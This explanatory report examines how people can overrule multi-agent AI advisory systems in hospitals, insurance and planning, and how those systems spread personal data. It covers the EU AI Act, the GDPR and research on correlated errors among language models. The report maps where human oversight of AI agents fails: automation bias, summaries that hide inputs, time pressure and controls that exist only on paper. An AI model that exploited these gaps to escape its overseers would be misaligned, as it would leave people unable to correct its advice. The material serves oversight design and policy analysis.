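# Human override and privacy limits in multi-agent AI advisory systems

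## How several AI agents produce one piece of advice

A multi-agent advisory system is a group of AI agents that work together on a case and give a recommendation to a person, who makes the decision. Hospitals are trying such systems in cancer treatment meetings, and at least one large insurer uses one for small claims. The user usually sees a single text, such as a proposed treatment or payout, and never reads most of the exchanges between agents that produced it. Each exchange can leave another copy of somebody's personal data. How easily a person can overrule the agents, and how widely the agents spread personal data, depend a good deal on how the system is structured.

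### Agents, coordinators and their arrangements

Each agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A model alone can only produce text, so it needs tools to do anything else. The model writes a request, such as a database query with a patient's number, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, defines an AI agent as a component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has a more demanding definition, in which an agent is a system that uses language models to meet a goal by breaking the task into subtasks and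 calling on outside services.

Weber defines an agent by its prompt, above all by its standing instructions ("you are a kidney specialist, check the dose"). The model that processes the prompt is in principle interchangeable. Three "specialists" may therefore be one model run three times under different instructions, which differs greatly from asking three doctors who trained in different hospitals. *TumorBoard* (2026), a research system for brain cancer cases, runs every variant on the same model with the same documents and computing budget, so that only the way the agents communicate differs. The stated reasons are that fluent consensus can conceal circular agreement, and that a group may look better than a single model merely because it generates more text.

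Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners with 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and found that 59% combined several models while 41% used one. The teams they interviewed gave their reasons for using several models as cost, speech, specialised fields such as chemistry, and the fear that a newer model would break a working set-up. A mix of models chosen for these engineering reasons does not amount to a second opinion.

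The coordinator is the agent or program that assigns the parts of a case to other agents and combines their results. Developers also call it an orchestrator, planner or manager. In a centralised arrangement, the coordinator makes every assignment and receives every result. Weber found that this pattern and a simpler variant, which only routes each request to the right worker, were the most frequent in the case studies of deployed systems on one developer platform. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) reports that central control helps oversight by providing clear points of intervention, but also creates a single point of failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that the specialised agents generally do not see the whole task, so they are unlikely to detect when the coordinator has split it badly or picked the wrong specialist.

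A sequential arrangement works like an assembly line. The designer fixes the order in advance, and each agent receives what the previous one produced. An early mistake travels down the line, but because the order is known, the designer can place a human checkpoint between any two stations. In a hierarchical arrangement the coordinator hands parts of the case to subordinate coordinators, each with workers of its own. Whoever sits at the top, human or program, may then be reading a summary of summaries. (Agents can also do without a centre and settle matters by voting or through a shared noticeboard, though Weber found central control dominant in practice.)

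Weber also compared where users can step in across 22 systems, relying largely on what vendors publish about them. With a typical "copilot", the user sees the result of each action and can keep or correct it. Prescribed workflows offer optional checkpoints. In the sampled systems where a model plans the steps itself, the user gets only the final result. The sample is small and illustrative, but the pattern makes sense because a plan that a model composes on the spot has no set stopping places unless a developer builds them in.

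### One case in an invented hospital

The hospital system, patient and guideline in this example are invented. The system has six agents. A retrieval agent reads patient records and clinical guidelines. Three specialist agents cover the heart, the kidneys and medication. A reviewer agent checks their opinions, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes one recommendation for a physician. The system is centralised, so the other agents report to the coordinator and not to each other.

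The patient is 82 and has an irregular heartbeat that raises her risk of a stroke. Her physician wants to know which dose of a blood thinner to prescribe. The hospital's guideline halves the dose for anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, or poor kidney function. Her kidneys are fine. Her record contains two weights, 66 kg from two years ago and 58 kg from last week. It also contains a letter about a psychiatric admission in 1998, which is irrelevant to the dose.

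| Step | Where a person could step in | Where copies of personal data arise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The physician opens the case and types the question. | The physician can narrow the question or exclude documents. | The question and patient number enter the coordinator's working memory and the log. |
| 2. The coordinator splits the question and instructs the other agents. | The physician could approve or change the plan. | Inter-agent messages carry the patient number and a short history. |
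| 3. The retrieval agent searches the record and the guidelines and sends a packet of extracts to the coordinator. | A nurse or physician could check the packet for gaps, old values and irrelevant papers. | Extracts leave the retrieval source and enter a message; the log keeps the query and perhaps the result. |
| 4. The coordinator forwards the packet to the three specialists, and each returns an opinion. | The physician could read the opinions separately or question one agent. | Three more copies of the packet arise, plus three new texts about the patient. |
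| 5. The reviewer compares the opinions with the guideline and passes them or sends them back. | The system could stop and call the physician if the opinions conflict. | The packet and all the opinions go to the reviewer. |
| 6. The coordinator writes one recommendation. | The physician accepts, changes or rejects it. | The recommendation and the decision enter the patient record, which is a retrieval source for the next case. |
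| 7. The system closes the case. | Staff could correct or delete what it keeps. | A summary may stay in long-term memory; the log remains. |

The middle column uses "could" because the physician's options depend on how the system is designed. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human feedback at set-up, during the task and after it. A designer can leave out feedback during the task, in which case the physician can give feedback only at steps 1 and 6.

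Suppose the retrieval agent picks the old weight. At 66 kg the patient meets only one of the three conditions, so each specialist agent reasons correctly from the wrong weight and recommends the full dose. The reviewer finds no error because it works from the same packet. The physician then receives a recommendation, supported by four agents, for twice the dose the guideline calls for. A nurse who knew the patient might have spotted the mistake in seconds at step 3, but at step 6 the physician can spot it only if the recommendation shows the weight and its date, or if the physician happens to remember how thin the patient has become.

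The psychiatric letter can follow the same route. If the retrieval agent includes it in the packet, all six agents will have had a copy by step 5, and a log that keeps full prompts will contain several copies.

Both accidents happened through the same mechanism. In ordinary retrieval, as Weber describes it, software cuts documents into pieces in advance and turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its content. It then does the same with the question and gives the model the pieces whose content is closest. Those pieces may be out of date or unnecessary. *VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with patient records, where retrieval by similarity returns disconnected fragments and can miss how events relate in time. Newer designs let an agent decide what to search for and search again, which may help with the weight but does not by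 itself keep the letter out.

Retrieval sources, memory and logs can all contain the same sentence about the same patient, but they serve different purposes. A retrieval source, such as the patient record, exists before the case. The hospital keeps it for its own reasons, and an agent fetches information from it. Memory is what the system keeps for later use. The AEPD divides it into short-term memory, which covers one run of a task, and long-term memory, which persists across sessions. It notes that a language model has neither until developers add them. A log records what the system and its users did, so that someone can trace a fault or an attack. The AEPD treats logs as a kind of "shadow memory" and points out a risk specific to shared components. When one model serves several tasks, its log collects prompts from all of them, including personal data about people who have no connection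 to one another.

VISTA Architect, which Kiiskinen and colleagues built at Stanford, converts a patient's record once into a stored network of dated clinical events with links back to the original notes. Agents then mostly query the network and go to the notes only for detail. Across 1,180 patients, 17,063 of 17,700 checked values were correct. The network is both a retrieval source for agents and a second, partly machine-written history of the patient. An error among the other 637 values will therefore recur in later queries until somebody corrects it.

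### Documented deployments and pilots

Insurance offers the clearest working example. Since July 2025, Allianz has used a system called Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils during power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* lists seven agents. A planner starts the work, and a "cyber" agent monitors data security. Four others check the customer's coverage, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due. An audit agent summarises all their decisions for a claims handler, who decides on the payment. The claim reaches the handler less than five minutes after the customer files it.

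Nemo's division of labour makes it multi-agent, although Allianz does not say whether the seven agents share a model. A person makes the final decision, based on a summary that an agent wrote. A later Allianz account, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, adds that experienced handlers receive potential rejections, staff are trained to challenge the recommendations, and managers compare the system's output with actual claim outcomes. Neither account gives the share of recommendations that handlers change, which would be more informative than the number of agents.

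The most fully hierarchical example in medicine is TrustedMDT, a pilot described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted*. One agent summarises the patient's record, another determines the stage of the cancer and a third drafts a treatment plan, and each has its own sub-agents. The system runs inside Microsoft Teams on Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator. According to the orchestrator's demonstration paper, *Demo* (2025), clinicians can address a single agent by name in the group chat, and the software has verification checkpoints and keeps a trail of intermediate results. On paper, these features would make the middle steps of the invented case visible. Specialists still make the final decisions, but the study uses anonymous cases and then simulated meetings, and the university wants further evaluation before any clinical use,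 so it will be some time before anyone knows how doctors overrule TrustedMDT when treating real patients.

Stanford has put a multi-agent system into routine use, though for a more modest task. *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*, by Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues, describes a tool that summarises patients' charts for display at the meeting where specialists discuss lung and other chest cancers. The specialists make the recommendations, but what the summary leaves out still affects their discussion.

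England's planning prototype, now called PlanAssist, is well documented but probably isn't a multi-agent system. It went into trials in Barnet, Camden and Dorset in May 2026. *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) describes how it gathers site data, finds the relevant policies, summarises neighbours' letters and drafts the report on an application for, say, a loft conversion. The planning officer reviews every line, can edit the reasoning, and approves or rejects. The paper mentions Google's Gemini models and a record of each step but no separate agents, which suggests that PlanAssist is a single system working through several prompts. Assessment times for householder applications have fallen by up to 58%, according to *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), and GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist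 AI for housing decisions* (2026) reports an extension to 12 more councils.

Germany's Federal Employment Agency runs a multi-agent system that processes requests to change the agency's software, according to Apolitical's *Germany AI agents that turn IT change requests into structured tasks*. The system does not give advice about benefit claimants. Pilots under the country's *Agentic AI Hub* (2026) come closer to decisions about people, as their tasks include housing benefit and naturalisation.

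### When advice works like a decision

All the organisations that use these tools for cases about people stress that a human decides. The AEPD distinguishes four degrees of autonomy: the agent proposes and the human operates; the two collaborate; the agent operates and the human is consulted or approves; the agent operates and the human observes. The invented hospital fits the first, most cautious degree, because the physician writes the prescription. Nemo is closer to the third, since the agents complete everything except the payment decision.

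A place on that scale describes the design, and practice can drift away from it. Suppose the physician follows 98 recommendations out of 100. The agents' text has then in effect set the dose for 98 patients. If the two rejected recommendations were the only wrong ones, the physician's review caught every error. But if the wrong ones were among the 98, the review missed them and only added delay. The rate alone isn't enough to tell these situations apart, though a rate near 100% is a good reason to look.

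Time pressure also makes human review harder. The University of Oxford cites a Cancer Research UK review which found that cancer teams often have less than two minutes to discuss a patient. In planning, MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a blog post from the responsible ministry, promises that a human officer will always take part, but also sets a long-term goal of "near instant processing" for routine decisions. It is hard to see how an officer could review every line of a draft report that quickly. The ministry may mean that only the preparation will be instant and that officers will have as long as they need to read the report, but the post leaves this unclear.

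In Allianz's German pet insurance, software alone handled 49.7% of claims in 2025, and the company tells customers that this can happen. If a Nemo handler confirmed every proposed payout within seconds, Australian customers would get much the same service, even though Nemo's output is called advice. Legal oversight duties can still depend on whether software decides or only advises. FINOS's *Human supervision and oversight*, part of a finance-industry blueprint for multi-agent systems, lists mechanisms to inspect, approve, correct or override what agents produce. Even if a developer provides all four as on-screen buttons, the handler needs a reason to doubt the summary and enough time to check it.

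## What counts as a human override

A human override occurs when a person decides to reject, change or reverse a multi-agent system's recommendation and that decision takes effect. If a physician clicks "reject" on a prescription but another program still sends it to the pharmacy, she has recorded her disagreement without overriding the system.

### Disregarding, changing, reversing and stopping

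In the hypothetical hospital, the agents recommend the full dose of a blood thinner for an 82-year-old because they used a weight recorded two years earlier. The physician can disregard the advice by closing the recommendation and working out the dose from the guideline herself, or change it by accepting the drug but halving the dose. Either way, she acts before the patient takes any of the drug.

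A reversal happens after someone has acted on the advice. For example, if the pharmacy already has the prescription, the physician must cancel it, write another and reach the patient. The new prescription corrects later doses but cannot undo a bleed caused by tablets the patient has already taken. The AEPD therefore recommends human approval before an agent does anything irreversible, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data.

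Stopping the system means halting the agents, in one case or in all of them. This isn't an override in itself, because the person who stops the agents isn't judging any particular recommendation. Earlier advice also stays in force. If a hospital switches off a faulty retrieval agent on Thursday, it still has to reverse the prescriptions that relied on that agent on Wednesday.

Different kinds of override require different technical means, and often different people. The physician can disregard or change advice with no help from the software, because she writes the prescription. To reverse a prescription, she needs the pharmacy's cooperation. The IT department probably has the power to stop all six agents.

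### Formal power and effective override

A person has the formal power to override when the rules and the software permit it. An override is effective if the person also has the knowledge, authority, time and technical means to make it when needed.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles a person can have in a system's decisions. In the first, the system cannot produce a decision without her contribution. In the second, it produces decisions by default and she can intervene. An older scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" right next to "the human has a limited time to veto", as if the second were only slightly more automated. Baum and Laux argue that the two roles differ in kind. A physician whose sign-off is mandatory has the first role, however routinely she signs. The requirement guarantees that nothing happens without her,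 but it doesn't guarantee that she would catch a wrong dose.

Timing also limits what counts as an override. Baum and Laux point out that only an intervention before the output takes effect can change that decision. Weekly log reviews improve later decisions, while a rule set in advance, such as barring the retrieval agent from using a weight more than three months old, constrains all of them. Such a rule would have prevented the error in the invented case more reliably than any amount of vigilance at the end, but it cannot replace an override because it covers only the errors that somebody foresaw.

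A high number of overrides does not prove that they are effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it just enough that person and system together outperform either alone. The last requires the person to accept good advice. A physician who halved every dose would catch the error in this case but leave other patients with too little protection against a stroke. Halving those patients' doses would be a false override, meaning an override of correct advice.

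### Four conditions, removed one at a time

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and they treat the four as jointly sufficient. The simplest way to see what each contributes is to imagine the physician without it but with the other three.

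Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the physician is wide awake, knows that the patient weighs 58 kg and wants to correct the dose, but the prescribing software ignores changes once the coordinator has filed its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it. A physician with a working "reject" button has no reason to press it if the recommendation omits the patient's weight. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, so she needs to know the weight and its date but not how a language model works.

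Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available actions and then carry it out. At the end of a very long shift, the physician may read "66 kg, two years ago" and be unable to concentrate on it. Sterz and colleagues mention both sleep deprivation and work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Dull work may be the more common danger in a hospital where the agents are nearly always right.

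Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, here a wish to reduce risk while giving other interests their due. The physician would lack them, even without malice, if she saw the old weight, understood what it meant and let the dose stand because correcting it would make her late. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to file a report after each override can make people more attentive, but may also discourage them from overriding when they expect to have trouble explaining their decision.

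Time is not one of the four conditions, but too little of it can undermine several of them. With only a few seconds per case, the physician cannot learn enough, and if the option to override disappears quickly, she also loses causal power. Competence is not a separate condition either, because it works through the others. The definition of effective override given above lists knowledge, authority, time and technical means, all of which an organisation can supply directly. Attention and good intentions have to come from the person, though her employer can easily damage both.

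Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague because an admissions tool and a factory robot call for different kinds of control. They also leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. This is reasonable for a philosophical account, but it gives a hospital no threshold to apply.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain listed uses and AI in certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The date for the listed uses was previously 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The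 consultancy EY counts medical devices among the regulated products, so if the invented dosing system qualifies as a high-risk medical device, its provider has until August 2028 to comply. The German pilots on housing benefit would more likely fall under the December 2027 date, because the listed uses include decisions on eligibility for public benefits.

Paragraph 4 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to deliver a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it do five things, listed as items (a) to (e), "as appropriate and proportionate".

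Under item (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. In the hospital, the relevant limitations are that the retrieval agent can return an outdated value and that all the specialists read the same packet. The physician would not learn about either from a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

Item (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (discussed in the next section). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests in a non-binding guide that providers include a "forced error" mode to test how readily users trust the system. Sterz and colleagues find item (b) oddly specific, since exhaustion, low motivation and other biases also need attention. Knowing about automation bias would not have helped the physician much, because she would still have had no weight to check.

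Item (c) requires that overseers can correctly interpret the output. Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14(4) never mentions the system's input. This omission is decisive in the hospital case, where the physician could interpret the recommendation perfectly and still prescribe twice the right dose, because the error was in what the agents had read. A good explanation can partly compensate for the omission. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the result to change. An explanation such as "at 60 kg or less, the recommendation would be half this dose" would give the physician a reason to look up the patient's weight.

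Item (d), the override provision, requires that the overseer be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act uses "override" for only one of these actions, while the broader definition above covers all of them except deciding not to use the system. Because the physician writes the prescription, she can already do most of this, and only reversal requires much from the software.

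Item (e) adds the ability to intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. A safe state is fairly easy to arrange for an advisory system, because the physician turns to the guideline when the agents stop. It is harder for a smart insulin pump, one of the running examples in AESIA's guide, because a pump that stops delivers no insulin.

Article 26(2) also requires the hospital, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues match most of these requirements to their own conditions, but find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law regulates conduct. They also describe Article 14(4) as a loose collection of items, ranging from a very concrete stop button to a vague duty to enable understanding.

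*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, that Article 14(4) presupposes a form of control that is difficult to establish over AI agents. In the invented hospital, this doubt has little force against item (d), because the agents cannot prescribe anything. It has more force against item (a), because a physician with a full waiting room cannot monitor the messages among six agents, and a provider that gives her a live feed of them has done very little to enable her to do so. Whether inspectors would notice depends on how they test compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments with real users. A later section discusses the choice between them.

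### "Meaningful" involvement under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The dose of a blood thinner surely affects the patient significantly, so the hospital's position depends on whether the dosing decision is based "solely" on automated processing.

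Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring human approval before a decision takes effect. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2017, the human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A hospital therefore could not comply by employing someone just to press "confirm".

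The AEPD has since set out criteria for assessing human review when agents are involved. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and the training to evaluate it. An assessor should also ask whether the organisation or outsiders pressure the reviewer, and whether the reviewer works diligently and has enough time for each decision. The reviewer's information should include relevant facts about the individual that the system did not take into account, which in the invented case means last week's weight. On this point the AEPD's criteria go further than the wording of Article 14(4).

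A signature may also come too late to make the decision a human one. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when lenders draw strongly on it. A patient whose physicians nearly always follow the agents could argue by analogy that the recommendation was the decision. Nobody knows yet whether courts would accept this argument for medical advice, where the physician has professional duties that a loan officer lacks.

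The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, subject to safeguards, but it keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use health data, so the change is smaller for a hospital than for a lender.

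California's regulations on automated decision-making technology define human involvement more concretely. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Someone who confirms recommendations within seconds would struggle to show any analysis. Unlike the AEPD's list, the definition does not cover pressure from the employer. Businesses already using the technology must comply with the regulations by 1 January 2027.

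### Assumptions that the European Data Protection Supervisor rejected

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The paper examines twelve common assumptions about automated systems and the people who oversee them, and rejects them all as too optimistic. It offers no legal interpretation, but it covers many of the problems that can keep someone from using a formal power to override a system.

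| Assumption | Why the EDPS rejects it |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected. | Real settings produce situations that nobody planned for. |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person. | It may not recognise its own limits, or may have no means of handing over. |
| Automation does not influence human judgement. | The output frames the options that people consider. |
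| If a person supervises, the decision is not automated. | People who accept an output because a machine produced it make the process automatic in effect. |
| Operators have the authority to decide. | Fear of the consequences, or of the system's apparent expertise, holds them back. |
| People and machines do better together. | Each can aggravate the weaknesses of the other. |
| Operators have suitable means to override. | Controls may be slow or unclear, and many systems favour automation over manual input. |
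| Explanations improve oversight. | A simple, plausible explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects. | Many errors are subtle, and a human safety net can become an excuse for less testing. |
| Operators know what to do. | Organisations often fail to explain when to intervene. |
| Operators are able to do it. | People are bad at taking over suddenly after a long spell of watching. |
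| Operators have fitting intentions. | Targets and employers' interests can pull them the other way. |

The medical example closest to the invented hospital is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments that were sometimes unsafe. Doctors were formally free to ignore its advice. According to the EDPS, Watson's providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the advice with confidence.

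On intentions, the EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness. This is stronger evidence than most of the paper's cases, which describe failures of oversight and so can't show how often it fails. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite studies in which operators did catch a system's errors. The EDPS has good reason not to assume that oversight works, but its examples don't establish that oversight is hopeless.

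### Three hard cases

A physician who signs everything is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, with full formal power to override. As with the 98 followed recommendations out of 100, her record alone cannot establish whether her override is effective. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which the EDPS treats as a reason to question how independently the officers judged. When staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, meaning that the organisation treats the system as if it were acting alone. That seems the right default for this physician too. The hospital could rebut it by showing that she catches seeded errors, known mistakes placed in the advice as a test.

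A physician who sees only the final summary can effectively override some errors but not others. If the summary proposes a drug she knows the patient is allergic to, she can reject it. But she won't know that the patient's weight is outdated unless she opens the full record, which depends on whether she has time and any reason to suspect a problem. In the invented system, her override therefore fails for the kind of error the agents are least likely to catch themselves. Adding the weight and its date to the summary would fix much of this without requiring her to read any inter-agent messages.

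The third physician may override, but the hospital marks her down for delay. Suppose it expects her to close each case in four minutes, and checking a weight takes six. She is then penalized for every careful check but faces no penalty that day for signing carelessly. Poland's employment service put its advisers in a similar position between 2014 and 2019. The EDPS recounts that they could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

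A time limit on a physician's decisions does not by itself make her override ineffective, since patients also suffer when physicians are slow. Its effect depends on how the hospital treats justified delays. If the hospital stops the clock when she questions a recommendation, she can still have a real power to override it. If she has to justify each delay afterwards and the delay stays on her record, her override is only formal, at least for errors that take longer to check than the time limit allows.

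### Does oversight shift the blame?

Critics object that oversight duties mainly supply someone to blame. The EDPS quotes the researcher Madeleine Elish, whose term "moral crumple zone" compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs a crash, except that the person takes the damage instead of the technology. The paper compares this with aviation, where the label "pilot error" often hides poor training, flawed procedures or a badly designed cockpit. Gaube and colleagues find it especially worrying when people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. In the invented hospital, the physician's name is on the prescription, although the mistake happened three steps before she saw anything.

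The AEPD also warns that when an AI agent fails, organisations may be tempted to hold the supervisor responsible and ignore the wider faults that made the failure possible. It wants supervisors' responsibility to be clearly assigned and limited, and insists that their role cannot replace the care the data controller owes in designing the processing and choosing the system. The controller, here the hospital, is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. AESIA's guide is less careful. Its passage on automation bias places final responsibility with the people who interact with the system, though elsewhere the guide refers to the people of the provider and the deploying organisation. A hospital could therefore shift blame to the system's users by quoting only the first passage.

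Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the law leaves the deployer responsible. *Judges-in-the-loop*, an article about courts that use AI, points out that institutions deploying high-risk systems must ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that hides the weight and punishes delay would struggle to claim it had provided support. Sterz and colleagues offer a moral version of this reply. They hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also conditions for moral responsibility, so an employer that withholds one of them weakens its case for blaming the overseer. They also allow for shared responsibility, so the hospital does not escape responsibility merely because the physician could have acted.

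The reply explains well who ought to be held responsible for the wrong dose, but it gives less assurance about who will be. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ from theirs, and a deployer's duties under the AI Act do not settle whether a physician has been negligent. The physician might still have to defend her signature before a court or a medical board, and her best defence would be proof of what the screen showed her and how long she had to read it.

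## Why people defer to agents that agree

In the invented hospital, three specialist agents recommend the full dose and a reviewer agent passes their opinions. The physician seems to have more reason to sign than if a single agent had advised her. The idea that several advisers are safer than one has a respectable history. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the argument that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided that each is right more often than not and judges independently. Applied to a multi-agent advisory system, the argument needs three premises:

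1. Each agent is fairly accurate on the question at hand.
2. The agents' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by another more likely.
3. The person gives the agents' agreement the weight it deserves.

If all three premises hold, the physician is right to trust unanimous advice more than a single opinion. Independence is the most doubtful premise, because language models tend to have correlated errors, meaning that several of them get the same cases wrong.

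### What unanimity is worth

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient qualifies for the reduced dose, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and all three are wrong in 2.7% (0.3³). They therefore agree in 37% of cases, and when they agree they are right about 93% of the time (34.3/37). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, their unanimous answer is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K).

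Now suppose that in half the cases the agents share one source of error, such as a packet of extracts from the patient's record. In those cases they are right together (70%) or wrong together (30%). Across all cases, they are unanimously right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 34.3% = 52.2% and unanimously wrong in 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7% = 16.4%, so their unanimous advice is right only about 76% of the time. If they always share the source, the figure is 70%, the same as for one agent.

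| Cases in which the agents share an error source | How often they are unanimous | How often unanimous advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 93% |
| Half | 69% | 76% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

Frequent agreement should not reassure the physician much, because the more the agents have in common, the more often they agree and the less their agreement proves (see the middle column). She cannot tell from the recommendations alone whether the agents agree because the cases are easy or because they all read the same information.

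The accuracy premise also has a weakness, because average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on hard cases. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small language model answer each medical exam question eight times. On one standard set, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Today's best models are much stronger and would surely do better on the same questions. But every model is more often wrong than right on some questions, and when such a question is yes-or-no, adding more voters with the same weakness makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

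### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give a third. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed, which makes it doubtful that better models will make errors independent.

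The effect can be stronger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which one.

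*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts the correlation between models' errors into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The formula k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, gives about 2.2 votes for nine models with a correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, against a predicted 99.99%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings, but the shortfall is still large. The half-shared example above corresponds to a correlation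 of 0.5. With Kohli's 0.39, the same arithmetic implies that when three agents who are each right 70% of the time agree, their advice is right about 78% of the time.

Models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, but all 17 models tested on a set of mathematics problems failed on about 5% of them. A panel can therefore contain the right answer, at least in some subjects, but the person still has to work out which agent to believe.

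Buying models from different companies may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the models it rose slightly. This is because joint error depends on how often each model errs as well as on how far the errors overlap, so a second model's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its being different.

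In these studies, every model works from the same correct text. In a multi-agent advisory system, agents can also make the same error because they retrieve the same information. Even if the hospital had bought its three specialist agents from three different companies, all three would have read that the patient weighs 66 kg.

### When agents confer before they advise

Agents can also lose any independence they started with by reading one another's views. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) studied a system much like the invented hospital's. Three specialist agents analysed a medical exam question separately and voted. A coordinator summarised their analyses in a short report, which each agent read before voting again. A last step produced the final answer.

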